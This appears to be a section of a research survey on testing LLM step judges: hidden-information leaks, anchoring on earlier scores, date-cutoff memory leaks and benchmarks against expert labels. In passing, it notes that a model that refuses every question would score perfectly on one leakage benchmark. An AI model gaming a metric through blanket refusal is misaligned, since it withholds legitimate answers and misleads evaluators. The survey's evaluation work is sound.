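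DiagTrace separates gathering evidence from making a diagnosis, as Wang and colleagues intended, but does so by giving the tested model hindsight. A model that knows the patient has lupus can request the antibody test that confirms it. The request shows the model knows what evidence supports a diagnosis, but not that it would have ordered the test when the patient was only tired and sore. DiagTrace's "unavailable" replies also bring back the hint that SDBench's made-up results were meant to remove.

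The published report is an imperfect guide to good requests, too. It follows the order in which its authors described the case, and reviewers who checked two cases in full found problems with the order in both. It also includes treatments and their effects, which the models requested in only 6% to 24% of the cases that had them. This lowered the models' scores, although a doctor still looking for a diagnosis might reasonably leave treatment until later.

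None of these scores is based only on what the model knew when it made a request. Prefix-only judging could do this. The judge would see the opening description, the facts obtained so far and the new request, but not the reply, and would decide whether the request was a reasonable next step. In the jersey case, the judge could approve the question about range of motion, whatever the program sent back.

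## Checking that hidden information stays hidden

A leak occurs when information that a test is meant to hide still reaches the judge or the tested model. For example, a step judge that never receives the later steps may still get information about how the trace ended, and a model that gets a medical case in stages may have been trained on the whole case. Leaks come through either the prompt or a model's memory, and each needs its own check.

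### What the prompt gives away

Some prompts contain the answer by design. In *SCOPE-RL* (2026), a method for training reasoning models, the judge labels only traces that reached the correct answer, and it receives the problem, the correct answer and the whole trace before it labels any step. It probably needs this information to identify steps that needlessly abandon sound reasoning, but it also has to find invalid steps, which it could do from the prefix.

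Step numbers can leak hidden information more subtly. A prefix-only judge can infer from "step 4 of 4" that the pen solution ends at S4, or from "step 4 of 12" that the model kept working. Murugaboopathy and colleagues found that GPT-5-mini's errors vary with a step's position. In the last fifth of a trace, its pass rate for steps that restate earlier results was 43.9 percentage points below the experts' rate. For verification steps in the first fifth, its pass rate was 13.7 points above theirs. Numbering may not be the cause, since late steps can also be harder to check. A tester can check whether numbering affects the judge by giving it the same prefixes with the true total, a false total and no total.

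Replies can leak too, as when "Not Available" gave models a hint in Microsoft's diagnosis benchmark.

### Earlier scores

A judge's prompt may also contain an earlier verdict. In *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026) had eight models score 20 fixed texts from 0 to 5, with 4 as the pass mark. They used three conditions: the text alone, the text with a note that it was a revision, and the text with that note, an attempt number and an earlier score. They drew the earlier score at random from below the pass mark, so it carried no information about the text.

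The table compares the third condition with the first. The standardized effect, Cohen's d, divides the change by the spread of the scores.

| Judge | Change in mean score | Standardized effect | Change in pass rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | −0.706 | −0.44 | −22.3 |
| GPT-4.1 | −0.411 | −0.67 | −14.4 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | −0.269 | −0.25 | −4.4 |
| Llama 3.2 3B | −0.254 | −0.71 | −3.1 |
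| Qwen2.5-7B | −0.233 | −0.51 | −8.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | −0.072 | −0.18 | −5.7 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | −0.025 | −0.09 | +0.1 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | −0.009 | −0.02 | +4.2 |

The drop in mean score is distinguishable from zero for every judge except Llama 3.1 8B. It isn't clear whether the value of the earlier score causes the drop. On one creative-writing text, GPT-4.1's mean score fell from 5.00 to 4.80 with the revision note and to 4.36 with the earlier score, and the size of that score made almost no difference. The judge may have inferred that someone had already failed the text, which would be reasonable if the score were real. On a summary, however, each extra point in the earlier score raised GPT-4.1's new score by about 0.27.

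Warning the judge to disregard the earlier score did not help on that summary. GPT-4.1's score dropped by 0.43 points with the ordinary prompt and 0.46 with the warning. The warning worked better on a set of business messages that people had sorted into categories. There, a wrong earlier label cut GPT-4.1's accuracy from 76.3% to 68.5%, but with the warning, accuracy was 74.4% whether or not the judge saw the label.

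It is safer to leave earlier verdicts out of a step judge's prompt. This includes the judge's own verdicts on earlier steps, which GPRM puts back into its prompt.

### What the judge already knows

Removing the answer key doesn't hide the answer from a judge that can solve the problem, and any current model can work out that the pens fill 9 bags. *Do Before You Judge* (2025) gave judges their own answers as a reference. The judges caught more wrong answers when their own answer was right, but did worse when their own answer was wrong.

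A judge model may also grade from what it learned in training instead of from the prompt. *Judging Against the Reference* (Lee, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) replaced the reference answers to factual questions with wrong ones and asked 13 models to grade by them. The judges often rejected responses that matched the reference they had been given. On science questions with randomly swapped answers, GPT-4o's grading accuracy fell from 98.5% to 49.8%. The drop was much smaller for GPT-5, a newer model, whose accuracy fell from 97.6% to 95.3%.

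Such knowledge breaks the information rule in some tasks but not others. The 9 follows from the question, so a judge who works it out uses no information that the tested model lacked. But fatigue and joint pain are not enough to diagnose antiphospholipid syndrome, so a model that names it at once may have memorized a published case.

### Reasoning under a date cutoff

Researchers have tested whether models can set aside what they remember by asking about past events as if they had not happened yet. *ExAnte* (Liu, Wei and colleagues, 2025) is a benchmark with four tasks, each with a stated cutoff date. The model has to predict a share price a year ahead, give the date of an unexpected event, list facts about a topic, or list research papers. For the first two tasks, the benchmark first checks that the model remembers the answer when there is no cutoff, because a model can't leak what it doesn't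 know. The leakage rate is the fraction of responses that reveal knowledge from after the cutoff.

For share prices, a prediction within 3% of the real price counts as a leak. GPT-4o leaked 86.6% of the time when the prompt only gave a date, and 7.2% when the prompt also told it not to use later information. But the added instruction also raised the average distance between its predictions and those of human analysts from 72 to 491, so it often replaced a remembered price with a very poor forecast. With the same instruction, Claude 3.5 Sonnet still leaked 43.9% of the time. When the models listed research papers, every model leaked at least 38% of the time, whatever the prompt.

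The event-date task is harder to interpret. One question is when the cruise ship Costa Concordia ran aground, killing 32 people. If the model is supposed to answer as of a date before the accident, the question already reveals what will happen, and the model can obey the cutoff only by refusing to answer or guessing. The example printed in the paper also sets the cutoff at 28 January 2012, two weeks after the accident, so a correct answer would not be a leak.

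In *Simulated Ignorance Fails*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) avoided this problem by testing nine models on 477 questions from the forecasting site Metaculus. Some questions had been settled before any of the models finished training, and the rest were settled after all of them had. Telling the models to use only what was known before January 2023 closed 48% of the gap in forecasting error between the two groups of questions.

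Part of the remaining gap could come from difficulty, because the second group was settled later and a model that obeyed the instruction would be forecasting further ahead. Li and colleagues checked this with questions settled in late 2024, which DeepSeek-V3.2 could have learned about in training and GPT-5.1 could not. They used the Brier score, the squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (1 or 0), where lower is better. DeepSeek scored 0.136 and GPT-5.1 scored 0.204, although GPT-5.1 did slightly better on questions that were new to both. This is good evidence of a leak, but it involves only two models.

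The leaks rarely showed in the reasoning. When models were given the cutoff instruction and asked to reason step by step, 98.8% of traces from reasoning models and 98.2% of traces from other models contained no reference to later events. Yet the reasoning models had the larger gap, 0.097 compared with 0.067. A step judge that read these traces would usually flag nothing, so testers have to check the model's performance as well as its text for memory leaks.

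### Training a model to respect the cutoff

Ding, Wu and colleagues (2026) tried to train the skill in *Teaching Large Language Models When Not to Know*. GPT-5.4 wrote critiques of candidate answers, pointing out any facts from after the cutoff, and two small Qwen models learned to write such critiques. The table gives leakage rates in percent on expanded versions of two ExAnte tasks. Each arrow goes from the untrained model's rate with an ordinary prompt to the trained model's rate.

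| Model | Event dates | Facts about a topic |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 22.3 | 13.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.5 | 16.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 42.0 | 15.8 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 76.8 → 0.8 | 21.8 → 14.0 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 69.8 → 5.8 | 23.3 → 11.8 |

The near-zero leakage rates for event dates are less impressive than they look because that task doesn't measure answer quality. A model that learned to refuse every question would score perfectly. The topic task is harder to game because it also measures accuracy, which rose from 61.7% to 66.2% for the 7B model while leakage fell by about a third. But the leakage score counts only later facts that appear in the answer, and the forecasting results suggest that such facts can affect an answer without appearing in it.

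In Ding and colleagues' tests, the three frontier models leaked far less than the untrained Qwen models. This suggests that the failure does diminish with scale, although they write that it does not. But GPT-5.4 still revealed 49.6% of event dates when the cutoff was one day before the event, compared with 7.2% when it was 30 days before.

Explicitly telling the model not to use later information worked better than telling it "Assume today is…", and putting the cutoff before the question worked better than putting it after.

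### Changing the date to find the leak

Jia (2026), in *HindsightBench*, changes the date and watches whether the model's decisions follow it. The test uses 258 monthly snapshots of the US economy from 2005 to 2026, containing only figures published by that month. For each snapshot, the model proposes eight trades and says which way it expects the market to move. There are four versions:

- the data with the date and other context that identifies the period;
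- the data with only the date;
- the data with neither;
- the data with a false date, 66 months away from the true one.

The main measure is how much more often the model bets on a fall in crisis months than in calm ones. If adding the date to otherwise identical data widens this gap, the model is using its memory of the period. The false date gives a second check, because bets based on memory should follow that date even though the data come from another time. For Claude Haiku 4.5, the gap was 49.5 points larger when Jia sorted the months by their false dates than by their true ones.

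Among 15 models, both effects appeared in all six from 2026, four of the five from 2025, and none of the three from 2024 for which Jia could measure the effect of the date. Size did not explain the pattern. A 2026 model that uses only about 3 billion parameters at a time showed both effects, while the 70-billion-parameter Llama 3.1 showed neither, although it could recall what the market had done.

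"Hindsight" may be too strong a word for some of this. A trader in November 2008 already knew that banks were failing, so a model told the date could fairly bet on a fall. The test shows that the model has memorized information about the period, but it doesn't always show that the model uses information from afterwards. Jia also says that the leak need not be a memorized outcome.

Removing the date isn't always enough to stop a leak. For GPT-5.4-mini, the date widened the gap by 14.4 points, and the other context widened it by 19.4. Choosing only recent cases can also fail, because developers' published cutoff dates don't reliably show where a model's usable knowledge ends. Jia's estimates of that point were earlier than the official date for five of seven models, by up to eight months, and a month later for one.

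Five models also had measured cutoffs inside the period that the study had first treated as safely after training. One of them correctly dated 11 of 16 unlabelled snapshots from that period, but only 3 of 8 from after its measured cutoff.

The audit cost about $19 to $30 for a mid-priced commercial model. It needs repeating when the set-up changes, because one Qwen model's date effect was 19.3 points at one numerical precision and 5.6 at another.

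### The same steps with a different ending

*Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) lists "fallacy oversight" as a known bias of model judges, meaning they overlook faulty steps and go by the final result. The direct test is to keep the steps fixed and change the final result. In *A Comprehensive Evaluation of Cognitive Biases in LLMs*, Malberg, Poletukhin and colleagues (2024) applied the same principle to 30 biases, using pairs of prompts that differ only in the part meant to cause the bias. They found each bias in at least some of the 20 models, though their scenarios were management decisions.

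*VERIFY* (2025), a benchmark of visual puzzles, compared scores for the same reasoning with and without its final choice. Judges tended to give higher scores when the choice was included, even if it was wrong. The paper suggests that a final choice makes the reasoning feel complete. If so, comparing scores with and without the choice mixes the effect of seeming complete with the effect of what the choice is, so a test also needs to compare a right choice with a wrong one.

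In *An Enigma of Artificial Reason*, Sun, Yeo and colleagues (2026) compared how often models detect flawed reasoning when the final answer is right and when it is wrong. They built 1,001 solutions to mathematics problems with right answers and flawed reasoning, by removing a premise from the question, shuffling the steps, deleting a step or writing a circular argument. Nine reasoning models then graded the solutions. The best, Claude Fable 5, flagged a problem in 83.4% of them, GPT-5 in 51.6% and o1 in 25.2%. When both the reasoning and the answer were wrong, every model flagged a problem at least 97.4% of the time.

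Those two sets contain different kinds of flaw, so the answer can't account for the whole difference. Some flaws are also debatable. One solution labelled "circular" is for a problem in which a man has 60 vehicles and twice as many cars as trucks. The solution justifies its answer of 20 trucks with invented principles, and GPT-6 Astra gave it full marks. But the solution also includes a real check of the answer, that 20 trucks and twice as many cars make 60 vehicles. People recruited online did only about as well as chance at noticing deleted steps, although they caught 74.5% of the flawed solutions overall.

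Sun and colleagues then took flawed solutions that four open models had accepted and added 1 to each final answer, leaving the reasoning unchanged. The models rejected between 50.5% and 87.3% of the altered solutions. The final answer clearly affects the verdict, but this doesn't prove that the models judged the steps with hindsight. The new answer no longer follows from the reasoning, so a judge of the whole solution should reject it. The test also started only from accepted solutions, so it couldn't detect changes from rejection to acceptance. A better test would ask about a single earlier step, whose correct label doesn't depend on the final answer.

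Extra information can also help a judge. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot*, Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak (2026) found that a correct reference answer improved judging on questions with a single answer. But on news summaries, where many versions are acceptable, adding a correct reference summary removed 82% of the precision that judges had gained from seeing the article. One possible reason is that the judges treated harmless differences from the reference as errors.

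### A leak audit

The following procedure checks for leaks in the prompt and in memory, then measures what the ending does to a step judge.

1. Save the exact text of every request, including system instructions and file names. Search it for the final answer, the total number of steps and earlier verdicts.
2. Give the tested model only the opening of each case and ask how it ends, about 20 times. Then change a detail that alters the right conclusion. With 24 faulty pens, the answer to the pen problem is 8 bags, so a model that still answers 9 may be remembering the original.
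3. Collect 200 sound and 200 faulty steps from traces that end in the right answer. Use one step per trace and never the last. The labels must not depend on the ending, so plant the errors or have a program check the arithmetic.
4. Have the judge label each step three times, in separate calls. The first version stops at the step. The second adds the rest of the trace with its true ending. The third adds the same text with a false final answer.
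5. Run the first version again to see how many labels change by chance.

For S2, the second version ends "so 9 full bags" and the third ends "so 10 full bags". The false ending makes S4 wrong, but S2 is as wrong as it was before. If the judge can't solve the problems itself, both versions with an ending should also include the correct answer so that the judge can identify the correct ending.

The next table gives invented pass rates, in percent, for three judges.

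| Judge | Steps | No ending | True ending | False ending |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Sound | 90 | 96 | 80 |
| A | Faulty | 30 | 48 | 18 |
| B | Sound | 90 | 91 | 90 |
| B | Faulty | 30 | 16 | 17 |
| C | Sound | 90 | 94 | 84 |
| C | Faulty | 30 | 26 | 10 |

Judge A is biased. Seeing a right answer makes it pass more steps, both sound and faulty, and seeing a wrong answer makes it pass fewer. Its ability to tell sound steps from faulty ones, measured as the pass rate on sound steps minus the pass rate on faulty ones, falls from 60 points with no ending to 48 with the true ending. It is 62 points with the false ending, but only because the judge is stricter with all steps.

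Judge B gets useful information from the later steps. When it can see them, it passes about half as many faulty steps and still passes the sound ones, and the final answer hardly affects its verdicts. Its separation rises from 60 points to 75 with the true ending and 73 with the false one. With 200 steps, a pass rate near 30% has a standard error of about 3 points, so the difference between the two endings is too small to distinguish from noise.

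The later steps help Judge C, whose separation improves to 68 points with the true ending and 74 with the false one. But the final answer also affects its verdicts, since changing only that answer moves its pass rate by 10 points on sound steps and 16 on faulty ones. A tester could show this judge the later steps with the final answer removed, then check that its pass rate on sound steps does not fall.

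The tester should repeat the audit on traces that ended in a wrong answer, using a correct answer as the false ending. A judge may be lenient after a success without being harsh after a failure, and testing only traces that ended in correct answers can't show how it treats a real failure.

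## Testing the step judge against experts

A judge can pass a leak audit and still be bad at finding mistakes. To measure how well it finds them, a tester needs steps with known correct labels. The tester can have experts label real solutions or plant errors in sound ones. A tester who relies on experts should check how often they agree, because no judge can match labels that the experts dispute. Most published tests show the judge the whole solution, so they provide only indirect evidence about prefix-only judges.

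### Why plain accuracy misleads

When most steps are sound, a judge can score well by passing everything. Two other measures avoid this. Let p be the share of sound steps that the judge passes, and q the share of faulty steps that it rejects. Then

balanced accuracy = (p + q) / 2

balanced F1 = 2pq / (p + q).

Balanced F1 falls towards zero when either rate does, so a judge that misses nearly every error scores close to zero even if it passes nearly every sound step.

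Hard2Verify, the set of competition proofs from Pandit and colleagues, has 1,860 steps, of which experts marked 1,080 right and 780 wrong. A judge that marked every step right would have a plain accuracy of 58%, but its balanced accuracy would be 50% and its balanced F1 would be zero.

GPT-4.1 came close to doing this. It passed 98.24% of the sound steps but caught only 14.10% of the faulty ones, which gives it a balanced accuracy of 56.17% and a balanced F1 of 24.66%. Its plain accuracy works out to 63%, which looks mediocre but not useless.

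Neither balanced measure reflects how common errors are, though this affects how often a judge's rejections are correct. On Hard2Verify, GPT-5 passed 94.4% of sound steps and rejected 78.7% of faulty ones, and about nine in ten of its rejections were correct. If only 2% of steps were faulty, the same rates would produce about 16 correct rejections and 55 wrong ones per 1,000 steps.

The scores also depend on the judge and the experts using the same definition of an error. Under the strict convention, the pen solution has one right step and three wrong ones. A perfect judge of native errors would reject S2 and pass the rest, so it would catch only one of the three "wrong" steps. Its balanced accuracy would be 67% and its balanced F1 50%, even though it made no mistakes under its own definition.

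### What Hard2Verify tested

Pandit and colleagues released the benchmark in October 2025. They took 80 problems from ten recent competitions, including the International Mathematical Olympiad and the Putnam, an American university contest. The benchmark contains 200 step-by-step solutions to these problems, written by GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4 without tools. Most of the problems require a proof, so knowing a final answer isn't enough to judge the solutions.

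The annotation took over 500 hours and involved 52 annotators, 35 of whom had a graduate degree in mathematics or a related field. They had the official solution as an example of a valid approach. Their first labels then went through three rounds of review. A typical solution took 90 minutes to grade and another 63 to review.

The labels follow the strict convention, so a step that uses a theorem without meeting its conditions is marked wrong. When a proof leaves out a case, no single sentence is at fault, so the annotators marked the last step wrong. Pandit and colleagues don't say how often the annotators agreed before the reviews.

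The test covered 29 judges. The general models received the problem and the whole solution being judged, but not the official solution. The table gives results for eight of the judges, in percent.

| Judge | Sound steps passed | Faulty steps caught | Balanced accuracy | Balanced F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 94.4 | 78.7 | 86.5 | 85.8 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 88.2 | 78.6 | 83.4 | 83.1 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 94.8 | 67.3 | 81.1 | 78.7 |
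| gpt-oss-120b | 94.5 | 61.7 | 78.1 | 74.6 |
| o4-mini | 97.5 | 52.3 | 74.9 | 68.1 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 97.5 | 43.7 | 70.6 | 60.4 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B | 89.5 | 22.1 | 55.8 | 35.5 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 98.4 | 10.1 | 54.3 | 18.4 |

Twelve of the 29 judges scored below 50, the balanced F1 that tossing a coin for each step would give. The weaker general models failed mainly by passing almost every step. In one case, Gemini 2.5 Pro stated a general claim but proved it for only one input. The annotators rejected the step because the equality held at only one point, but a 36-billion-parameter judge from ByteDance passed it without mentioning the gap.

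Claude Sonnet 4, one of the three solvers in the benchmark, got over half its steps right, but only 4 of its 72 solutions were right throughout. The strict labels partly explain this contrast, because one early mistake also counts against every step that relies on it. Errors were most common in the middle of solutions, after a few good steps.

### The older benchmarks

ProcessBench and PRMBench were the standard tests before Hard2Verify and are now mainly of historical interest. About nine in ten ProcessBench problems have a single checkable answer. A language model created the errors in PRMBench by altering correct solutions to fairly easy problems.

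Good scores on ProcessBench did not carry over to the harder proofs in Hard2Verify. Qwen2.5-Math-PRM-72B's balanced F1 for finding the first error was 78.3 on ProcessBench and 37.3 on Hard2Verify. Llama 3.3 70B's fell from 58.0 to 2.5, and its published rates imply that it located the first error in 2 of Hard2Verify's 158 flawed solutions.

The Qwen figure is less precise than it looks. Pandit and colleagues used 100 of the solutions to tune the reward models' pass marks, and the published rates are consistent with testing the model on only 100 solutions, 18 of them sound. If so, the model accepted 10 of the 18 sound solutions and found the first error in 23 of the other 82. Process reward models usually score a step from the text up to that point, so the solution's ending is unlikely to have skewed its scores.

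They also describe this score as worse than random guessing, which they put at 50. That baseline is too high for a task that requires naming a step. Suppose a guesser says "no error" half the time and otherwise picks one of nine steps at random. It would accept half the sound solutions and locate the first error in about 6% of the flawed ones, giving it a balanced F1 of about 10.

### More thinking, more votes and self-checking

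Pandit and colleagues tried two ways of using more computation for judging, showing the judge the whole solution in both. Letting gpt-oss-120b reason for longer raised its balanced F1 on steps from 61.5 at the lowest effort setting to 74.6 at the highest. Taking a majority vote over 4 to 16 quick attempts by the smaller gpt-oss-20b made almost no difference.

Their explanation is that checking steps is a sequential task, which several rushed readings can't replace. The voting rule may matter too, since a majority vote misses any error that the judge misses in most attempts. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* instead rejected a step if the judge rejected it in any of eight attempts. Under that rule, GPT-5.4 mini caught about 90% of the faulty steps in Hard2Verify when given whole solutions, though each added attempt can also add false alarms.

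Another option is to change the judge's strictness directly. *The Hidden Signal of Verifier Strictness* (2026) does this by adjusting a model's internal activations while it judges. On Hard2Verify, this method beat a majority vote of eight by 2.2 points of F1 and used about a seventh of the computation.

Asking judges to label every step also changed how well they found the first wrong step. Gemini 2.5 Pro's balanced F1 was 52.5 when the prompt asked for the first wrong step and 62.8 when a program derived it from the judge's labels for all the steps. GPT-5's score rose from 69.7 to 75.7, but the ByteDance model's fell from 45.2 to 33.6.

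When the three solvers judged their own and one another's solutions, Gemini 2.5 Pro accepted 92.9% of the correct steps in its own solutions and 85.1% of those in GPT-5's. It also caught a smaller share of the errors in its own solutions than in those of the other two models. This isn't clear evidence of favoritism, because GPT-5 also caught the smallest share of errors in Gemini's solutions. All three models caught the largest share in Claude Sonnet 4's.

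Pandit and colleagues also argue that checking a solution is easier than writing one. For nearly every problem, the share of steps that a model labelled correctly was higher than the share it had written correctly. But a judge that passes every step will label as many steps correctly as the solver got right. To score higher, it only needs to catch a few errors without raising as many false alarms. The comparison therefore only weakly supports their hope that judges can be less capable than the models they check.

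### Planting errors in sound solutions

A tester who plants errors knows where each one is and can make as many as needed, but planted errors may not resemble the mistakes models really make.

In March 2026, Mittal and Arike released C2-Faith, a set of solutions with one rewritten step each. Besides the prefix-only test, they had judges read the whole solution and find the rewritten step.

| Judge | Reported an error | Named the right step | Average position of its guess |
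|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 89.3% | 57.6% | 0.82 steps early |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 88.4% | 55.8% | 0.44 steps early |
| o4-mini | 94.2% | 68.0% | 1.20 steps early |

According to Mittal and Arike, the judges may stop at the first step that looks suspicious. This fits the judges' many false alarms on unaltered solutions. Some of the "detections" in the table are therefore false alarms that happened to occur in flawed solutions.

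The altered solutions are also unnatural, because only one step changes and the later steps still follow from the original version. If someone changed S1 in the pen problem to "12 × 8 = 86" and left S2 as "96 − 15 = 83", a judge could notice the mismatch between 86 and 96 without doing the multiplication. A model that made this mistake would normally carry 86 forward. Prefix-only judging removes this clue because the judge never sees the later steps.

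The evidence that every rewritten step is wrong is indirect, and includes all three judges catching 79.8% of them. Mittal and Arike suggest that combining the judges could push detection above 98%. However, rejecting a step whenever any of the three flags it would also reject at least 29.6% of sound steps, because DeepSeek alone rejects that many.

In a third test, Mittal and Arike removed 10%, 30%, 50% or 70% of the steps in the middle part of each of the 450 solutions, or one to six steps from a solution of median length. Each judge saw only what remained and scored its completeness from 0 to 4. With 10% removed, the judges' average scores were between 3.75 and 3.90, and the reference was 3.47. With 70% removed, the averages were between 2.91 and 3.29, and the reference was 2.17.

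The judges seem too generous, but how much too generous is uncertain. The reference scores come from GPT-4.1, one of the tested judges, which had the full solution and a list of the deleted steps. The deletions were also random. Experts had approved every deleted step as useful, but a competent reader may not need a line of routine algebra.

Planted errors can also show whether a judge checks the reasoning or only the answer. *Does CoT-Pass@k Really Check the CoT?* (2026) tests this by damaging the reasoning and the answer separately. One version deletes the last quarter of the reasoning but keeps the right answer, while another keeps the reasoning and replaces the answer. A third replaces the right number with the same wrong one everywhere, so the solution looks consistent. A judge that rejects the first version must have read the reasoning, because the answer is still correct.

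People can plant subtler errors than a program can. In *Can LLMs Reliably Grade Olympiad Proofs?*, Ospanov, Feng and colleagues (2026) started from official solutions to six problems from the 2025 US olympiad. They chose a target grade for each new version and added errors to bring the proof down to that grade. The resulting set has only 48 flawed proofs, which limits how much the results can show about any one type of error.

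### How far experts agree

Two experts graded each of those proofs from 0 to 7. They gave the same grade 58% of the time and were within one point of each other 85% of the time. On a measure that gives more weight to large disagreements, they agreed with each other better than any of the 20 tested models agreed with the expert grades.

Experts disagree more about whether a proof's logic is correct than about whether its final result is. In *IMProofBench* (2025), a set of research-level problems, pairs of graders agreed 93.7% of the time on whether the final result was correct, but only 66.7% on whether the solution contained incorrect logic. Graders who each applied the incorrect-logic label to a random half of the solutions would agree 50% of the time.

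Cohen's kappa corrects for such chance agreement:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement).

Two annotators who each pass 90% of steps at random will agree on 82% of them, but their kappa will be zero, where 1 means perfect agreement. In *IMProofBench*, exact agreement on the 0-to-3 grade for overall progress was 56.2%, and kappa was 0.40.

Benchmark builders usually settle disagreements before publishing labels. In *Reliable Fine-Grained Evaluation of Natural Language Math Proofs* (2025), the experts discussed every proof on which their grades differed by more than a point. Other builders drop the disputed cases. *Pseudo-Formalization for Automatic Proof Verification* built a test from referee reports on 39 AI-written research proofs. It removed the proofs from one error-prone system and any others on which the referees disagreed, which left 16. The remaining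 labels are more reliable, but a judge tested on them faces fewer borderline cases than it would in real use.

High agreement doesn't guarantee correct labels either. Annotators who have all read the ending can share the same hindsight bias or miss the same error. Some sources of labels are also incomplete. A second test in the same paper uses 100 mathematics papers whose authors later announced corrections. After eight attempts, GPT-5.4 mini missed about 40% of the announced errors, whether it read the whole paper or one block at a time along with that block's premises. It also flagged several other places per paper, but nobody knows how many of those were real errors that the authors never mentioned.

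### Whether checking needs the strongest models

Expert labels take a long time to produce, so testers would like a faster judge they can trust. *Do We Need Frontier Models to Verify Mathematical Proofs?* (Naik, Shabadi and colleagues, 2026) compared GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3.1 Pro with four smaller open models as judges. The judges saw complete olympiad-level proofs without a reference solution and gave one verdict on each proof as a whole. Experts had already graded the proofs, and in most of the data only proofs with full marks counted as correct.

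Balanced accuracy ranged from 76.6% for Qwen3.5-35B to 87.7% for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The smaller models were much less consistent when they judged the same proof three times. Consistency is useful but proves little on its own, since a judge that passes everything is perfectly consistent.

The prompt mattered at least as much as the model. A strict prompt that required step-by-step checking cut GPT-5.2's balanced accuracy by up to 27.3 points, mostly because it led the model to reject correct proofs. Naik and colleagues suggest that checking step by step can make a judge miss how the rest of the proof resolves an apparent problem, though the prompt was also harsher in other ways. If they are right, prefix-only judges should be especially prone to this error. *Evaluating Research-Level Math Proofs via Strict Step-Level Verification* (2026) found a similar trade-off on 21 research proofs. A judge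 of whole proofs caught 8 of the 10 flawed ones, while an agent that checked step by step caught all 10 but failed to verify 3 of the 11 valid ones.

The smaller models' main weakness was accepting flawed proofs. They sometimes repeated the faulty argument as their own, or supplied a missing justification and then passed the proof. Naik and colleagues used an automated search to write 12 prompts, each with a different approach. One has the judge repair the proof and reject it if it needs real repairs. With gpt-oss-120b as the judge, at least one prompt found the annotated error in 137 of 140 flawed proofs, while the strictest prompt alone found it in 108. GPT-5 Mini wrote the error annotations, and the researchers checked 15 of them.

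The final version makes 12 calls with 8 different prompts and accepts a proof if at least 8 of the 12 verdicts are positive. Requiring a positive verdict from every prompt would have rejected too many good proofs. On one dataset, the 12-call version raised Qwen3.5-35B's balanced accuracy from 75.5% to 85.2%, about level with the frontier models. The frontier models had only one call per proof, so the comparison doesn't show how accurate they would be with the same 12 calls.

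Giving the judge a reference solution seems to close the gap more cheaply. In *Cost-Effective Automated Judging of Natural-Language Mathematical Proofs*, Grayzel (2026) gave judges the whole proof and a correct one to compare it with. On 200 olympiad proofs, gpt-oss-120b agreed with the human pass-or-fail verdict 87.5% of the time (κ = 0.72) at a total cost of $0.32. Claude Opus 4.7 agreed 85.5% of the time (κ = 0.68) and cost $32.45. Failing every proof would have given 71.5% agreement and a kappa of zero. The difference between the two models is within the noise, and gpt-oss-120b averaged 85.1% over four runs.

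A step judge may be good enough to compare models but not to certify a single proof. In *Towards Robust Mathematical Reasoning* (2025), an automatic grader's average marks for 14 models correlated with experts' marks at 0.96 on basic problems and 0.93 on advanced ones. The paper still recommends that people check individual grades, because errors in opposite directions cancel out in an average.

### Newer judges and harder proofs

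*AdvancedMathBench* (Kong, Wu and colleagues, July 2026) covers some of the newest models that have detailed scores on expert-labelled proofs. The test has 888 model-written proofs at undergraduate and doctoral level. Experts read each proof in full and separated errors that invalidate it from slips that are easy to repair. The judge models also saw the whole proof and had to explain their verdicts. Another model then compared each explanation with the experts' analysis, and its assessments matched people's 96.7% of the time.

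| Judge | Valid proofs accepted | Invalid proofs rejected | Invalid proofs rejected for the right reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78.9% | 73.3% | 55.1% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 78.1% | 70.6% | 55.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.0% | 49.0% | 39.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 95.2% | 38.7% | 32.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 96.4% | 37.9% | 35.0% |

About a quarter of GPT-5.5's correct rejections therefore came with a wrong or incomplete reason. A test that counts only verdicts would give these rejections full credit. GPT-5.5 also wrongly rejected 95 valid proofs, and in 94 of those cases it treated a harmless omission or choice of notation as a real error.

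Being good at writing proofs didn't make a model good at checking them. Claude Opus 4.8 was second only to GPT-5.5 at proving the undergraduate problems, but it accepted most of the invalid proofs it judged.

These rates are probably lower than they would be on ordinary proofs, because Kong and colleagues kept proofs on which a smaller judge had wavered. On Hard2Verify, gpt-oss-120b rejected 80% of the flawed solutions, about twice its rate here. Who wrote the reasoning may also affect how well judges assess it. *RealMath-Eval* (2026) reports a substantial gap between judges' performance on model-written reasoning and on students' work.

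On the 16 refereed research proofs, GPT-5.5 found 54% of the 24 known errors when it read each proof as a whole. It found 66%, with about the same precision, when it checked one block at a time with that block's premises. This is encouraging for premise-only judging, but the difference is only about three errors.

Later models do very well on a different task, grading finished agent runs. *Evidence-First Agentic Verification* (2026) tested judges on this task, including on 411 criteria about how the agent had worked. With a checking system called Sauron, GPT-5.6 Sol reached an F1 of 0.97 on those criteria and Claude Fable 5.1 reached 0.96. Checking a stated criterion is probably easier than searching a proof for an unknown mistake.

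### Choosing the balance of errors

Balanced scores give equal weight to missed errors and false alarms, but few users care about both equally. When valid solutions are rare and valuable, for example, wrongly rejecting one is the worse mistake. In *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) therefore set a fixed limit on the share of valid solutions that a judge may reject and measure how many invalid ones it filters out.

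Let v be the share of solutions that are valid, and let p and q now apply to whole solutions. For each valid solution found, the experts have to read

1 + (1 − v)(1 − q) / (vp)

solutions. On Hard2Verify, with at most 5% of valid solutions rejected, a single verdict from gpt-oss-120b filtered out 54.4% of the invalid ones. The method that Nie and colleagues propose filtered out 84.7%. If one solution in twenty were valid and the judge passed 95% of those, the experts would read about ten solutions for each valid one in the first case and four in the second.

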